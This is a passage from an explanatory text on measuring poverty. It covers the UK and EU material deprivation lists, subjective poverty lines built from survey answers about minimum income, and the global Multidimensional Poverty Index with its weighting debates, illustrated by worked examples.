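The statisticians who revised the list in the 2010s had no poll on necessities, so they added the share of people who had each item to the share who wanted it but could not afford it, and looked for a total of at least 70%. They also dropped items that did not fit well with the others, including a washing machine, a telephone and a television.

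According to The Brussels Times' *Youth deprivation stagnant across EU as overall poverty risks worsen in 2025*, 6.3% of the EU's people were severely deprived in 2025. Among people aged 15 to 29, the rate was 5.8% across the EU, but 15.1% in Romania and 14.7% in Greece. Because every country uses the same list, a poor country can have a high rate even if its people are about equally poor. The EU's 60% income line would not show this.

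The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has measured child deprivation since 2004, and added pensioners and working-age adults later. It used to give each item a weight equal to the share of people who had it, so that lacking something nearly everyone had counted for more. This made sense in principle, but the scores were hard to interpret. It also had a perverse effect in recessions, because when fewer people could afford to replace a broken cooker, being unable to do so counted for less.

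McKnight and colleagues reviewed the questions for the department. They ran focus groups on a list of 103 items, cut it to 35 and tested those in the government's main household survey in 2022. Their new lists include a damp-free home, reliable internet access and, for working-age adults, appropriate clothes for work or a job interview. The department adopted the new questions in 2023/24 and now uses a simple count, which is easier to understand but gives a child's meals and the family's contents insurance equal weight.

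*Households Below Average Income* (2026), the department's annual statistics, gives the latest British figures. The table compares them with the EU's.

| Measure | Threshold | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU, severe material and social deprivation | 7 of 13 items | 6.3% (2025) |
| UK working-age adults, material deprivation | 5 of 21 items | 21% (2024/25) |
| UK children, material deprivation | 4 of 22 items | 24% (2024/25) |
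| UK children, deep material poverty | 4 of 13 items | 13% (2024/25) |

The British rates are much higher, but the lists and thresholds are so different that this is little evidence that Britain is poorer than the rest of Europe. British figures from before 2023/24 can't be compared with later ones because the questions changed that year. Child deprivation fell from 28% to 24% the following year, but the fall was not statistically significant.

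The government introduced its measure of deep material poverty in December 2025 with its child poverty strategy. *Deep material poverty* (2025) describes a measure based on the 13 items on the children's list that at least 85% of people had called necessities. The cutoff excluded holidays, school trips, internet access and contents insurance. A child is in deep material poverty if they lack at least four of the 13 items, the same threshold as for material deprivation. The rate was 14% (2.0 million children) in 2023/24 and 13% a year later.

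Eight of the 13 items concern the household and five concern the child. Because the measure simply counts missing items, a child in a damp, badly decorated home whose parents cannot save or replace a broken washing machine is in deep material poverty, even if the child has good meals and plenty of clothes and toys. The measure does not class a child as in deep material poverty if the child lacks three meals a day, fresh fruit and vegetables and enough clothes but has everything else on the list. Such cases are probably rare, since parents who cannot afford to feed their children will hardly ever have money to save.

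The government will judge its strategy by two measures, this one and the share of children below 60% of median income after housing costs. It expects the number of children below that line to fall from 4.0 million to 3.6 million by 2029/30. It has no forecast for deep material poverty, because that also depends on things such as families' savings and support networks, which *Our Children, Our Future* (the 2026 baseline report on the strategy) describes as impossible to model. But the measure can show improvements that an income line misses. If a landlord gets rid of damp, the family lacks one fewer thing, although its income is the same.

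### Is there a consensus?

Mack and Lansley argued that their list represented a public consensus. They found that people of different ages and classes mostly agreed on which items were necessities, though some groups felt more strongly about particular items. Stephen McKay, a social policy researcher, examined the 1999 survey and found only limited agreement. Men and women chose about the same number of items on average, but the number varied widely within each group. Social classes also differed markedly in their support for some items.

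Both findings can be true, because groups can agree on average when their members do not. Two people picked at random from the 1983 survey would agree about heating 94% of the time, since 97% of respondents called it a necessity. They would agree about television only half the time, because opinion was split 51 to 49. The survey is good evidence that most people want a minimum well above survival, but weak evidence that they agree on what that minimum should be.

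The 50% rule is hard to defend as a test of consensus. The Swedish sociologist Björn Halleröd pointed out that consensus implies everybody agrees, and that a cut-off of 50% is arbitrary. With that cut-off, a difference of three percentage points put the television on the list and left the best outfit off. Majority voting is, however, a familiar and easily justified way to settle a disagreement. McKnight and colleagues suggest calling the items "socially perceived necessities", a term that implies less agreement. The 85% rule for deep material poverty comes closer to a real consensus, but it leaves out most of the social activities that Townsend considered central to poverty.

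Halleröd also proposed dropping the majority cutoff and counting every item, weighted by the share of people who consider it necessary. A television would then count for 0.51 and a best outfit for 0.48, whereas under the cutoff only the television counts. Researchers would still decide what goes on the list. Halleröd criticised this in the 1983 survey, although *Breadline Britain 1983* notes that the list drew on focus groups with households on low and middle incomes.

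A majority vote also leaves out needs that matter mainly to a minority. In 1983, 60% of people aged 65 and over considered a telephone a necessity, compared with 35% of those aged 25 to 34. It did not win a majority overall, so the survey did not count an elderly person who could not afford one as lacking a necessity. The UK now has separate lists for children, working-age adults and pensioners, which solves this problem for age but not for ethnicity. A national survey usually includes too few people from any one ethnic minority to test whether they would have chosen the same list. Even with a sample of more than 16,000 households, the government's statisticians could not give reliable rates of deep material poverty for individual ethnic minorities in 2023/24.

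Asking about enforced lack solves part of this problem. Someone who doesn't eat meat can say they don't want a roast joint, and won't be counted as deprived of it. But a need that most people don't share, such as the hair braiding raised in the MIS groups, won't be on the list.

### When people say they don't want it

Piachaud's distinction between people who cannot afford something and people who do not want it depends on respondents accurately reporting why they go without it. Some poor people may be too ashamed to say that they can't afford something, especially for their children. Others may have gone without something for so long that they have stopped wanting it, which philosophers and economists call adaptive preferences.

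There is fairly strong evidence that some people who say they do not want or need something actually cannot afford it. In earlier work on European households, McKnight found that poorer people were more likely than richer people to say they lacked necessities for reasons other than cost. The share giving such reasons also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, when incomes were falling, which is unlikely to reflect a sudden loss of interest in things such as holidays. In Britain, she found that poorer parents were more likely to say that their children did not want or need school trips, swimming, hobbies or friends round for tea.

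These results don't show how many of the answers were inaccurate. Poorer people may have different priorities, and a parent struggling with the heating bill may sincerely regard swimming as unnecessary. But if some people say they don't want things because they have given up on having them, the survey will tend to miss people in the most entrenched poverty, since older people and people who have been poor for a long time are the most likely to give that answer.

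An alternative is to count everyone who lacks an item, whatever their reason, as Townsend did. That would include people who have adjusted to poverty, but also people who prefer the radio to television. It works better for some items than others. Hardly anyone chooses to fall behind with bills, for example, so the UK's previous measures counted people who had fallen behind without asking why. McKnight and colleagues suggest researching whether more items could be treated this way, and whether surveys could question children aged 11 and over directly instead of relying on their parents. For now, the new UK survey asks whether people have an item and then, if they don't, why they lack it, with the same set of possible reasons for every age group.

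### Necessities and luxuries

McKay also tested whether people who said they could not afford necessities had spent their money on other things. The 1999 survey included 19 items that respondents did not vote necessities. If people buy necessities first, someone who cannot afford two or more of them should have none of these 19 items. McKay found that 99.8% of people in that position had at least one.

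The figure is less damning than it looks. Having at least one of 19 items is a low threshold, and most of the items were hardly luxuries, since the researchers had considered them plausible necessities. One was a car, which someone in a village without a bus may need to get to work. People who had a car were much more likely than those without one to call it essential. People may also have bought things before they became short of money, and selling an old appliance would not pay for a holiday.

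McKay's result shows that whether people "can't afford" something depends on more than their income. A couple who run a car and have no money left for a holiday can truthfully say they cannot afford one. Another couple on the same income who take the bus and go on holiday will not count as deprived of a car or a holiday if cars are not on the list of necessities. Halleröd, Bradshaw and Holmes made the same point in 1997. People whose priorities match the majority's are less likely to count as deprived than people with the same amount to spend whose priorities differ.

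Some governments combine deprivation with low income. Ireland counts people as poor only if they meet both conditions, and the UK publishes a combined measure for children whose families lack at least four items and have less than 70% of median income. On that measure 14% of children were deprived in 2024/25, compared with 24% when income was not considered. Adding an income test excludes well-off people with unusual priorities, but it also excludes families with incomes above the threshold and unusually high costs. Disability is a common reason for such costs. In 2023/24, 65% of children in deep material poverty had a disabled person in the family, compared with 44% of children below the government's low-income line after housing costs.

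## Poverty lines from asking people how much income they need

Some economists have asked households how much income they need, instead of using baskets, budgets or lists of necessities to set a poverty line. Their reasoning is that a family with unusually high costs knows what it has to pay for, even if whoever sets the line does not. A line based on households' answers is called a subjective poverty line.

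In *The Poverty Line*, Goedhart, Halberstadt and colleagues (1977) asked heads of families to name the minimum income for their own family. Economists call this the minimum income question. One version, in Flik and van Praag's *Subjective Poverty Line Definitions* (1991), asks for the "absolute minimum net income for a household such as yours" and explains that the household could not make ends meet on less.

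### Where the answers cross the incomes

If everyone whose income is below the amount they name counted as poor, a surgeon on 90,000 a year who says she needs 100,000 would be poor, and a pensioner on 9,000 who says he can manage on 8,000 would not. Goedhart and colleagues found that people name higher minimums the more income they have and the larger their family. Van Praag had already named the effect of income "preference drift", in which people judge an amount of money against what they are used to.

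The minimum income people say they need rises with their actual income, but more slowly, so at some income the two are equal. People below that point typically say they need more than they have, and people above it say they need less. Goedhart and colleagues took this point as the poverty line. One argument for it is that people at that income are just about managing, so they know from experience how much money that takes, while high earners have to guess.

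To find the crossing, researchers fit an equation to the survey answers:

ln(minimum) = a + b × ln(size) + c × ln(income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, size is the number of people in the household, and c measures the preference drift. At the line, the stated minimum and the actual income are the same amount, y*. Putting y* in both places and solving gives

ln(y*) = (a + b × ln(size)) / (1 − c)

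Suppose a survey gives a = 3.8, b = 0.12 and c = 0.6. For one person, ln(y*) = 3.8/0.4 = 9.5, so the poverty line is about 13,360 a year. For two people, ln(y*) = (3.8 + 0.12 × 0.693)/0.4 = 9.708, so the line is about 16,450. The table shows the equation's predictions for people living alone.

| Actual income | Minimum they typically name | Counted as poor? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,230 | Yes |
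| 13,360 | 13,360 | On the line |
| 20,000 | 17,020 | No |
| 40,000 | 25,800 | No |

How much sense the method makes depends on the size of c. If c were 0, rich and poor would name the same sum, and that sum would be the line, in effect an absolute minimum agreed on by the public. If c were 1, a person with twice the income would name twice the minimum. Everyone would then feel short of money, or comfortable, by the same proportion, and there would be no income at which people named a minimum equal to what they had. Milanovic and Jovanovic (1999), in *Change in the Perception of the Poverty Line During the Times*, describe the line as fully relative when c is 1, and report that most studies put c between 0.4 and 0.7.

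"Relative" here means relative to the respondent's own income, which differs from its meaning in the EU's 60% line. If all incomes doubled and people's answers still followed the same equation, the line for one person would stay at 13,360. It would rise only if people began to expect more because their neighbours had more, which would raise *a* in the equation. The Gallup polls that Fisher cites suggest that this happens.

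### Other ways of asking

The Leyden poverty line, named after the Dutch university city where researchers developed it, uses a longer question. Respondents name the household income they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good in their own circumstances. Van Praag treats the six amounts as points on a curve that gives each income a welfare score between 0 and 1. If someone answers 8,000, 12,000, 16,000, 24,000, 32,000 and 48,000, the geometric mean is about 19,600, and that income scores 0.5. The analyst then chooses the score that marks poverty, usually 0.4 or 0.5, and finds the crossing point as before. For this respondent, an income somewhat under 17,000 scores 0.4. The choice of poverty score is a convention, and the scores depend on the assumption that "insufficient" means the same level of welfare to everybody.

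A Belgian team led by Herman Deleeck took the argument about people who are just managing more literally, calculating the line only from households that reported some difficulty in making ends meet. Flik and van Praag compared the three approaches and found the Leyden line the most statistically precise and Deleeck's the least, presumably because his method discards many respondents. Precision matters when a government uses the line to count the poor or set a benefit, but a precise line can still be too high or too low.

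Eurostat uses a simpler question and does not calculate a line in euros. Interviewers ask how easily a household makes ends meet, and Eurostat counts people as subjectively poor if the answer is "with difficulty" or "with great difficulty". The Brussels Times' *Over 40% of EU households have difficulty making ends meet* reports that 17.4% of households were in that position in 2024, while 26% managed easily or very easily and the rest were in between.

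Star.gr's *Eurostat* puts subjective poverty at 17.6% of the EU's people in 2025. Enikos.gr's *Αποκαλυπτικά στοιχεία της Eurostat*, a Greek news report on the same release, gives 42.5% as the share who struggled to cover their household's needs. That share must include people who answered "with some difficulty", although the report describes them all as struggling a great deal. Counting that answer more than doubles the rate.

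In poorer countries, many households would find it hard to name an income because they grow much of their food and earn irregularly. *Measuring Poverty Using Qualitative Perceptions Of Consumption Adequacy* (Pradhan and Ravallion, 2000) therefore uses surveys in Jamaica and Nepal that instead asked whether a family's food, housing and clothing were adequate for its needs, and combines the answers with what the family spent. Suppose 30% of families spending 2.00 a day say that their food is adequate, as do 50% of those spending 3.00 and 70% of those spending 4.00. Then 3.00 is roughly where people stop feeling short of food, and a subjective poverty line is derived from points like this.

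In both countries, the overall poverty rate based on people's answers was close to the rate based on the separate "objective" line. This gives some support to both methods, because only one of them relies on opinions. But the two lines differed notably over which regions and kinds of household were poor. A government could therefore use either line to estimate the national total, but its choice would affect where it sent money.

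### Small changes in the answers

Minor changes in wording can matter. Beegle, Himelein and Ravallion (2009), in *Frame-of-Reference Bias in Subjective Welfare Regressions*, cite Conti and Pudney's finding that small redesigns of questions about satisfaction with life and work changed the answers a lot, especially among women. Wording probably affects answers to questions about money too. A 1979 American survey asked for the very smallest income a family would need, living where it did and meeting the expenses it considered necessary. A family with a large car loan might include the repayments when answering that question but leave them out if asked for an "absolute minimum".

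Calculating the line from the crossing point makes this worse. If a new wording raised everyone's stated minimum by 5%, the line would rise by about 13%, from 13,360 to roughly 15,090. This is because the method divides by 1 − c, which is 0.4 in the example. A 10% increase in the answers would raise the line by 27%. The higher the preference drift, c, the more the method magnifies any error that respondents share.

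Another problem is that lines based on subjective questions often rise little with household size, which implies that people save a great deal by living together. In the example, a second person adds only 23% to the line, and a family of four needs only 52% more than someone living alone. In the 2026 Minimum Income Standard, by contrast, a couple renting privately needs 42% more than a single adult renting privately.

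Preference drift seems unlikely to explain the gap, because solving for the crossing point already allows for it. A couple sharing 20,000 are used to living on less than a single person with 20,000 to spend, and in the example they name a minimum only 9% higher. Solving for the crossing point raises the difference to 23%. A more likely explanation is that one adult usually answers for the whole household and may not know what the others go without. Parents who have stopped going out in the evening may also not see this as a loss, and so leave it out of what they need. A benefit system built on these lines would give large families little extra for each child.

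### Getting used to being poor

Surveys of necessities miss some people who have stopped wanting what they cannot afford. The minimum income question can miss them too, but using the crossing point as the line partly reduces this problem. A pensioner on 9,000 who says that 8,000 is enough still counts as poor, because the line depends on everyone's answers, not just his.

The protection is only partial, because people on low incomes help to determine where the line falls. If years of hardship led people on 10,000 to name 10,000 as their minimum instead of 11,230, while people on 40,000 still named 25,800, a new curve through those two points would put the line at 10,000. An 11% drop in the poorer group's answer would lower the line by 25%. Someone living on 11,000 would no longer count as poor, although nothing about their life had changed. Eurostat's question offers no such protection, because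 a household's members are classified solely by that household's answer.

Greece may show the opposite effect. Enikos.gr reports that 67.2% of Greeks were subjectively poor in 2025, against 36.1% of Bulgarians, although severe material and social deprivation was almost equally common in the two countries (14.9% and 15%). If Greeks and Bulgarians judged their finances by the same standard, their answers should be closer. Real median income in Greece was 22.3% lower in 2025 than in 2010, while it rose by 25.4% across the EU. Many Greeks are presumably comparing their income with what they used to have, and some are still paying for commitments they made then. The gap between the countries is much smaller, 87.1% against 76.9%, when people who report only some difficulty are included.

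Ravallion and Lokshin also found, in Russia, that a household's current income was a weak guide to whether its members considered themselves poor or rich. Past incomes, health, education, employment and the average income of the area helped to explain the answers. Some of these are reasons to trust people's own judgement. Illness, for example, makes a given income harder to live on. The influence of the area's average income is harder to interpret. It could mean that people suffer from being poorer than their neighbours, or only that they have a different idea of what "poor" means.

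### Testing whether people use the same scale

To separate these possibilities, Beegle and colleagues added descriptions of imaginary households, called vignettes, to a 2007 survey of 4,860 households in Tajikistan. Respondents first placed themselves on a six-step ladder, with the poorest people at the bottom and the rich at the top. Later they placed four imaginary households, which differed in land, education, diet, clothing and whether they could heat their home in winter, and then placed themselves again. Everyone judged the same four households, so if one respondent put a household on step 2 and another on step 4, they were using the ladder differently.

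The worry was that people know only the part of society they see. Suppose a poor villager has met nobody richer than the typical person in the country, and a rich townsman has met nobody poorer than that typical person. Asked how well off they feel on a scale from 1 to 3, the villager, the townsman and the typical person might all choose 2, and the survey would show no link between wealth and feeling well off.

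The first self-ratings matched spending only loosely. The researchers sorted households by spending into six groups, each with as many households as had placed themselves on the corresponding step. In the lowest spending group, 43% had placed themselves on step 3 or higher, and 19% of the richest tenth had chosen one of the bottom two steps. After judging the vignettes, a quarter of respondents moved their own household to a different step, though most moved only one step.

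The vignettes confirmed that people had quite different ideas of what the steps meant. But these differences caused little of the bias the researchers had feared, either in the estimated link between a household's spending and its rating or in most of the other relationships that researchers usually study.

The team also used vignettes in Guatemala and Tanzania. According to the World Bank's *Living Standards Measurement Study*, the Tanzanian survey covered 450 households in one district, with stories about topics such as food security and the quality of medical care. *Can Subjective Questions on Economic Welfare Be Trusted?* (Ravallion, Himelein and Beegle, 2016) again found that people's scales varied widely, and concluded that this casts considerable doubt on what subjective poverty rates mean.

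Differences in what people mean by "poor" can distort poverty rates with little effect on estimated relationships, such as the one between income and ratings. If some people set a high standard for being poor and others a low one, and neither type is concentrated among the rich, the differences roughly cancel out in estimates of how much an extra dollar raises a rating. They do not cancel out in a count of people below step 3, which depends on how many respondents set the standard high. A region where people call only those who go hungry "poor" will report less poverty than an equally poor region where people use the word more broadly.

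Researchers estimate the crossing-point line from relationships across the whole sample, so individual quirks affect it less than they affect Eurostat's rate. But the line also depends on the general level of the answers, and vignettes about a ladder cannot show whether a whole population names its minimum too high or too low. Beegle and colleagues note that the Leyden method is open to the same concerns about bias.

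Ravallion, in *Poor, or just feeling poor?*, accepts the criticisms but still thinks that a line below which people tend to consider themselves poor is arguably the most appealing way to define poverty. He would not use self-assessments as a measure of welfare in their own right, and this evidence seems to support him. Comparing subjective poverty in Greece and Bulgaria, or deciding which family gets a benefit, relies on the part of the answers that the vignettes showed to be unreliable. A family that knew its benefit depended on its answer would also have a reason to name a high figure.

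Ravallion would use the answers to help weigh different kinds of hardship against each other. This relies only on the relationships that held up fairly well. If a rise of 0.1 in the logarithm of income raises people's ratings by 0.05 of a step, and a long illness in the family lowers them by 0.1, a family with a sick member needs about 22% more income to feel as well off as a healthy one. Anyone who measures poverty by counting several deprivations must decide how much weight to give illness relative to lost schooling or a leaking roof, usually with much less evidence.

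## The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

The best-known measure that counts several deprivations at once is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, launched it in 2010 and now publish it for more than 100 developing countries. It uses surveys that record things like whether a household has electricity and whether its children are in school, but not whether the household could afford better. The index gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each.

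### Ten indicators and two cut-offs

The index follows a counting method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster (of the FGT measures) published in 2011. The analyst chooses indicators and gives each a weight and a cut-off that separates deprived people from the rest. The table shortens the definitions in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025).

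| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | anyone under 70 is undernourished | 3/18 |
| Child mortality | a child under 18 has died in the past five years | 3/18 |
| Years of schooling | no eligible member has completed six years | 3/18 |
| School attendance | a child of school age, up to class 8, is not attending | 3/18 |
| Cooking fuel | it cooks with solid fuel such as wood, dung or coal | 1/18 |
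| Sanitation | it has no improved toilet, or shares one | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | its water is unsafe, or a round trip of 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | its floor, roof or walls are of natural or makeshift materials | 1/18 |
| Assets | it has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list including a radio, telephone, bicycle and refrigerator | 1/18 |

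The two health indicators together carry a third of the weight, the two education indicators another third, and the six living-standards indicators the remaining third. A household's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators in which it is deprived. Everyone in the household gets the same score, so the index cannot show inequality within a household.

OPHI applies a second cut-off, counting a person as poor if their score is at least one-third, or 6/18. When a survey covers all ten indicators, none weighs more than 3/18, so deprivation in one is not enough. For example, a family that has lost a child but lacks nothing else on the list is not counted as poor.

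Here are four households of equal size.

| Household | What it lacks | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | A member is undernourished, a child is out of school, and there is no electricity | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7/18 | Yes |
| X | All six living-standards items, though everyone is well fed and schooled | 6/18 | Yes |
| Y | A member is undernourished, the family cooks with wood, and there is no electricity | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5/18 | No |
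| Z | Nothing | 0 | No |

The incidence, H, is the headcount ratio. The intensity, A, is the average score of the poor, and the MPI is the two multiplied together:

H = 2/4 = 0.5

A = (7/18 + 6/18)/2 = 0.361

MPI = H × A = 0.181

If everyone were deprived in every indicator, the MPI would be 1. Because it includes A, the MPI changes when people who stay poor become more or less deprived, but the headcount doesn't. The next table shows what happens if one of the three households without electricity gets it.

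| Who gets electricity | H | A | MPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.361 | 0.181 |
| Household W | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Household X | 0.25 | 0.389 | 0.097 |
| Household Y | 0.5 | 0.361 | 0.181 |

Connecting household W leaves the number of poor people unchanged but lowers their average score, so the MPI falls. Connecting household X takes its score below one-third, so it no longer counts as poor, and the MPI falls six times as far for the same improvement. Intensity (A) rises because only the more deprived household is left in the average, which makes A easy to misread on its own. Connecting household Y does not change the MPI, because Y was not poor. An agency that wanted to reduce the MPI quickly would look for households exactly on the cut-off, much as an agency judged by the headcount looks for people just under an income line, but it would also get some credit for helping other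 poor households.

The index also breaks down by indicator. In the example, three households have no electricity but only two of them are poor, so the share who are both poor and without electricity is 0.5. OPHI calls this a censored headcount ratio. Multiplying each indicator's ratio by its weight and adding the results gives 0.181 again, of which nutrition accounts for 23% and electricity for 15%. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that this kind of breakdown shows different needs in two poor Nigerian states. Nutrition and child deaths matter more in Yobe, and water and electricity matter more in Sokoto.

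A country with a smaller share of poor people can have a higher MPI if its poverty is more intense. In Tanzania 47.2% of people were poor in 2022, compared with 45.1% in Senegal in 2023. But poor people in Senegal lacked 50.2% of the weighted items on average, compared with 46.9% in Tanzania, so Senegal had the higher MPI (0.226 against 0.221).

Each MPI indicator is a yes or a no, so the index does not measure how severe each deprivation is. A mildly underweight child and a starving one count the same. OPHI partly makes up for this by publishing the share of poor people who are destitute, using harsher cut-offs such as severe undernutrition or no toilet at all. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) proposes including depth in the index itself by scoring people on their position in a reference distribution for each indicator. Choosing that distribution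 would add another judgement to those the method already requires.

### The first recorded rise

According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion people are poor by this measure, 18.9% of the 6.3 billion in the 108 countries it covers. Sub-Saharan Africa has 616 million poor people, just over half its population. Children account for 617 million of the global total.

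The number of people in multidimensional poverty is 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first increase since the index began. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of the increase, or 31%, to updated population estimates in 95 countries without new surveys. The remaining 35.7 million come from the 13 countries with new surveys, as Global Issues' *Rise in poverty is ‘a wake-up call for the world’* (2026) also explains.

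The 15.8 million results from OPHI's method, which multiplies the poverty rate from a country's latest survey, however old, by a recent population figure. If the last survey found 40% of people poor in a country of 50 million, and the population has since grown by 2.5%, the estimated number of poor people rises from 20 million to 20.5 million, even if the true rate has fallen. Alkire and colleagues accept that an unchanged rate is a strong assumption, but they also think it gives governments an incentive to collect new data.

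The 35.7 million is harder to interpret. Some of it also comes from population growth. In Angola and Zambia, for example, the share of people in poverty fell but the number rose. UNDP attributes the rest to changes in poverty rates and differences in which indicators the surveys covered, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Nigeria's figures suggest that the effect of differences in coverage could be large. allAfrica reports two Nigerian poverty rates for 2024. The first, 38.7% or 90 million people, is up from 33% in 2021 and comes from data that OPHI adjusted to be comparable over time. On this basis, the number of poor Nigerians rose by 17.9 million, the largest increase of any country. The second, 48.7% or 113 million people, comes from the latest survey without those adjustments. The difference of 23 million people depends on how much of the survey OPHI uses. Nutrition data can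 cause such a gap, since a survey that weighs and measures adults as well as small children will find more households with an undernourished member. Our World in Data explains that OPHI uses the latest surveys to compare countries and the adjusted data to follow a country over time. UNDP describes the global rise as like-for-like but lists indicator coverage among the causes, so the 51.5 million should not be read as a count of people whose lives got worse.

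The evidence that poverty has worsened in Nigeria itself is stronger, because the adjusted series shows an increase. Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Guinea and Kyrgyzstan also recorded increases over their latest periods. But 33 of the 89 countries with comparable data have halved their MPI in under 15 years. In Eswatini the poverty rate fell from 38.7% to 8.0%.

Old surveys are a persistent weakness of the index. In the 2025 round, only 60 of 109 countries had data from 2019–20 or later, and 38% of poor people lived in the other 49. OPHI drops countries whose surveys are too old, and in 2025 these included Ukraine and Nicaragua. The supply of new surveys has also become less secure, because in January 2025 the American government stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, which provided the data for 44 countries.

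### Apples, oranges and the price of a mud floor

Soon after the launch, Martin Ravallion, then research director at the World Bank, objected in a guest post on Oxfam's blog that the index adds up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. When statisticians total a family's consumption, they add up items such as rice and bus fares using their prices. Economic theory justifies this under certain conditions, because people who can choose how much of each item to buy will keep buying until the last unit of each is worth its price to them. Ravallion pointed out that no comparable theory supplies the weights for an MPI, and that there is no consensus on them.

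The weights still imply trade-offs. Three living-standards indicators weigh as much as one health indicator, so a child's death adds as much to a family's score as a mud floor, a wood stove and a lack of electricity together. Few people would accept that as a value judgement. It could also influence spending. Suppose a government can end a poor family's undernutrition for 1,000, or give it a proper floor, a gas cooker and electricity for 600. If the family stays poor either way, both reduce the MPI equally, and an official judged by the index would choose the cheaper option.

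Decancq and Lugo (2008) argue in *Setting weights in multidimensional indices of well-being and deprivation* that weights determine such trade-offs only in combination with the other steps of an index. In the electricity example, the weight was 1/18 for all three households, but a connection lowered the MPI six times as much in household X as in household W, and not at all in household Y, solely because of the second cut-off.

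One of the three main replies from defenders of the index is that any poverty measure requires many judgements besides setting weights. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a chapter from a book on the Alkire-Foster method, lists the purpose of the measure, the unit, the cut-offs and the poverty line among them, and notes that measures based on income alone need several choices too. The history of the $3.00 line supports this point. Alkire and colleagues justify giving each of the three dimensions a third of the weight by arguing that they matter about equally for policy. This is a reason to be open about the weights, but it doesn't show that they are right.

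Another reply is that prices are often missing where they would be most useful. A child's survival has no market price, and neither does piped water in a village with no water company. Ravallion partly allowed for this in *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, recommending prices only "when appropriate". But without prices, the analyst also has nothing to check the weights against, except perhaps evidence of the kind Ravallion later favoured, on how much each hardship lowers people's ratings of their own lives.

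Ravallion would rather publish a credible set of separate indices than combine them into one. The strongest reply is that separate indices don't show whether the same people have several problems. Suppose that in each of two towns half the people live in households with an undernourished member and half in households where nobody has six years of schooling. Separate indices would be identical for the two towns. If the same people have both problems in one town, they score 6/18, and the town has a headcount of 0.5 and an MPI of 0.167. If the two halves are different people in the other town, everybody scores 3/18, nobody is poor and the MPI is zero. The MPI captures a real difference that the separate indices miss, but it also reports no poverty in a town where every household is deprived in either nutrition or schooling, which is a good reason to publish the separate figures as well.

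To measure how deprivations overlap, all the information about a household must come from the same survey. Ravallion complained that this prevents analysts from using the best data for each dimension. But using separate sources is worse if the aim is to count people with several deprivations. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (2026) puts the country's poverty rate on a national index at 5.0%, but because the data are incomplete, the bounds on the estimate run from 2.0% to 17.4%.

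### Do the rankings survive other weights?

If the weights are a judgement, it matters how much the results depend on them. One way to check is to score the four households three more times, giving a different dimension half the weight each time and the other two a quarter each.

| Dimension with half the weight | Score of W | Score of X | Score of Y | H | MPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a third each) | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.181 |
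| Health | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| Education | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| Living standards | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.5 | 0.208 |

Moving weight to health hardly affects the MPI and leaves the headcount the same, but it changes which households are counted as poor, adding household Y and removing household X. Household W is poor under all four sets of weights because it is deprived in all three dimensions.

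Alkire and Maria Emma Santos, who built the global index, tested in their early work whether its country rankings depended on the weights and the poverty cut-off. The large majority of pairs of countries stayed in the same order when any one dimension was given half the weight, and when the cut-off was set anywhere from 20% to 40%. This supports broad comparisons, but the test is not very demanding, because under almost any weights a country where most people are poor will rank as poorer than one where hardly anyone is. The order of countries with similar scores, such as Tanzania and Senegal, is much less secure.

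The North Macedonian study gives more detail, using 13 indicators within one country. The poverty rate is 2.6% when the geographic domain has a weight of one-third and 9.5% when it has a weight of two-thirds. The ranking of municipalities remains similar (its correlation with the original is at least 0.93), but only six of the ten most deprived stay in that group. Halving the distances that count as too far from services raises the rate from 5.0% to 13.2%. A ministry could rely on such an index for a general map of deprivation, but not for choosing the ten worst places to fund.

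The one-third cut-off is also a matter of judgement. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* calls it "a normative decision, not a technical default". OPHI also publishes figures for two other cut-offs, counting people as severely poor if they score at least 50% and as vulnerable if they score from 20% up to one-third. allAfrica reports 952 million vulnerable people and 534 million severely poor people in 2026. Lowering the cut-off to one-fifth would therefore raise the number of poor people from 1.2 billion to about 2.1 billion, and raising it to one-half would reduce the number to 534 million.

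### Deprivations that the surveys miss

When an indicator applies to nobody in a household, OPHI treats the household as not deprived in that indicator. A couple in their late seventies living alone cannot be deprived in nutrition, because that indicator excludes anyone over 70. They also cannot be deprived in school attendance or in child mortality, which relies on interviews with women aged 15 to 49. They can score at most 9/18, and to count as poor they must lack either all six living-standards items, or six years of schooling and three of those items. A family with young children has more ways to count as poor. About one in three children are poor, compared with about one in seven adults. The indicator rules may explain a little of this gap, although large families in poor villages surely explain more.

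Nutrition data are especially patchy. The Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, run with the UN children's agency, UNICEF, were the source for 51 countries in 2025, and almost all of them measured only children under five. Where only young children were measured, the index does not count a household of undernourished adults as deprived in nutrition. The Demographic and Health Surveys usually measure women aged 15 to 49 as well, but in Egypt and some other countries they have left out women who have never married.

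If a survey leaves out an indicator, OPHI divides its weight among the others in the same dimension. Bangladesh's 2022 survey did not cover cooking fuel, so the other five living-standards indicators weigh 1/15 each instead of 1/18. A Bangladeshi family that cooks on gas but is deprived in the other five scores 5/15 and counts as poor, while an identical family in a country with full data scores 5/18 and does not. The effect is larger for health and education. If a survey has no data on child deaths, nutrition carries the whole one-third weight for health, so one undernourished person is enough to make the entire household count as poor.

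The global MPI has no indicators for violence, insecure work, chronic illness or what children learn at school. It also excludes income by design, because it complements money-based poverty lines. A family can be poor by one measure and not by the other.

### Joining an income line to legal rights

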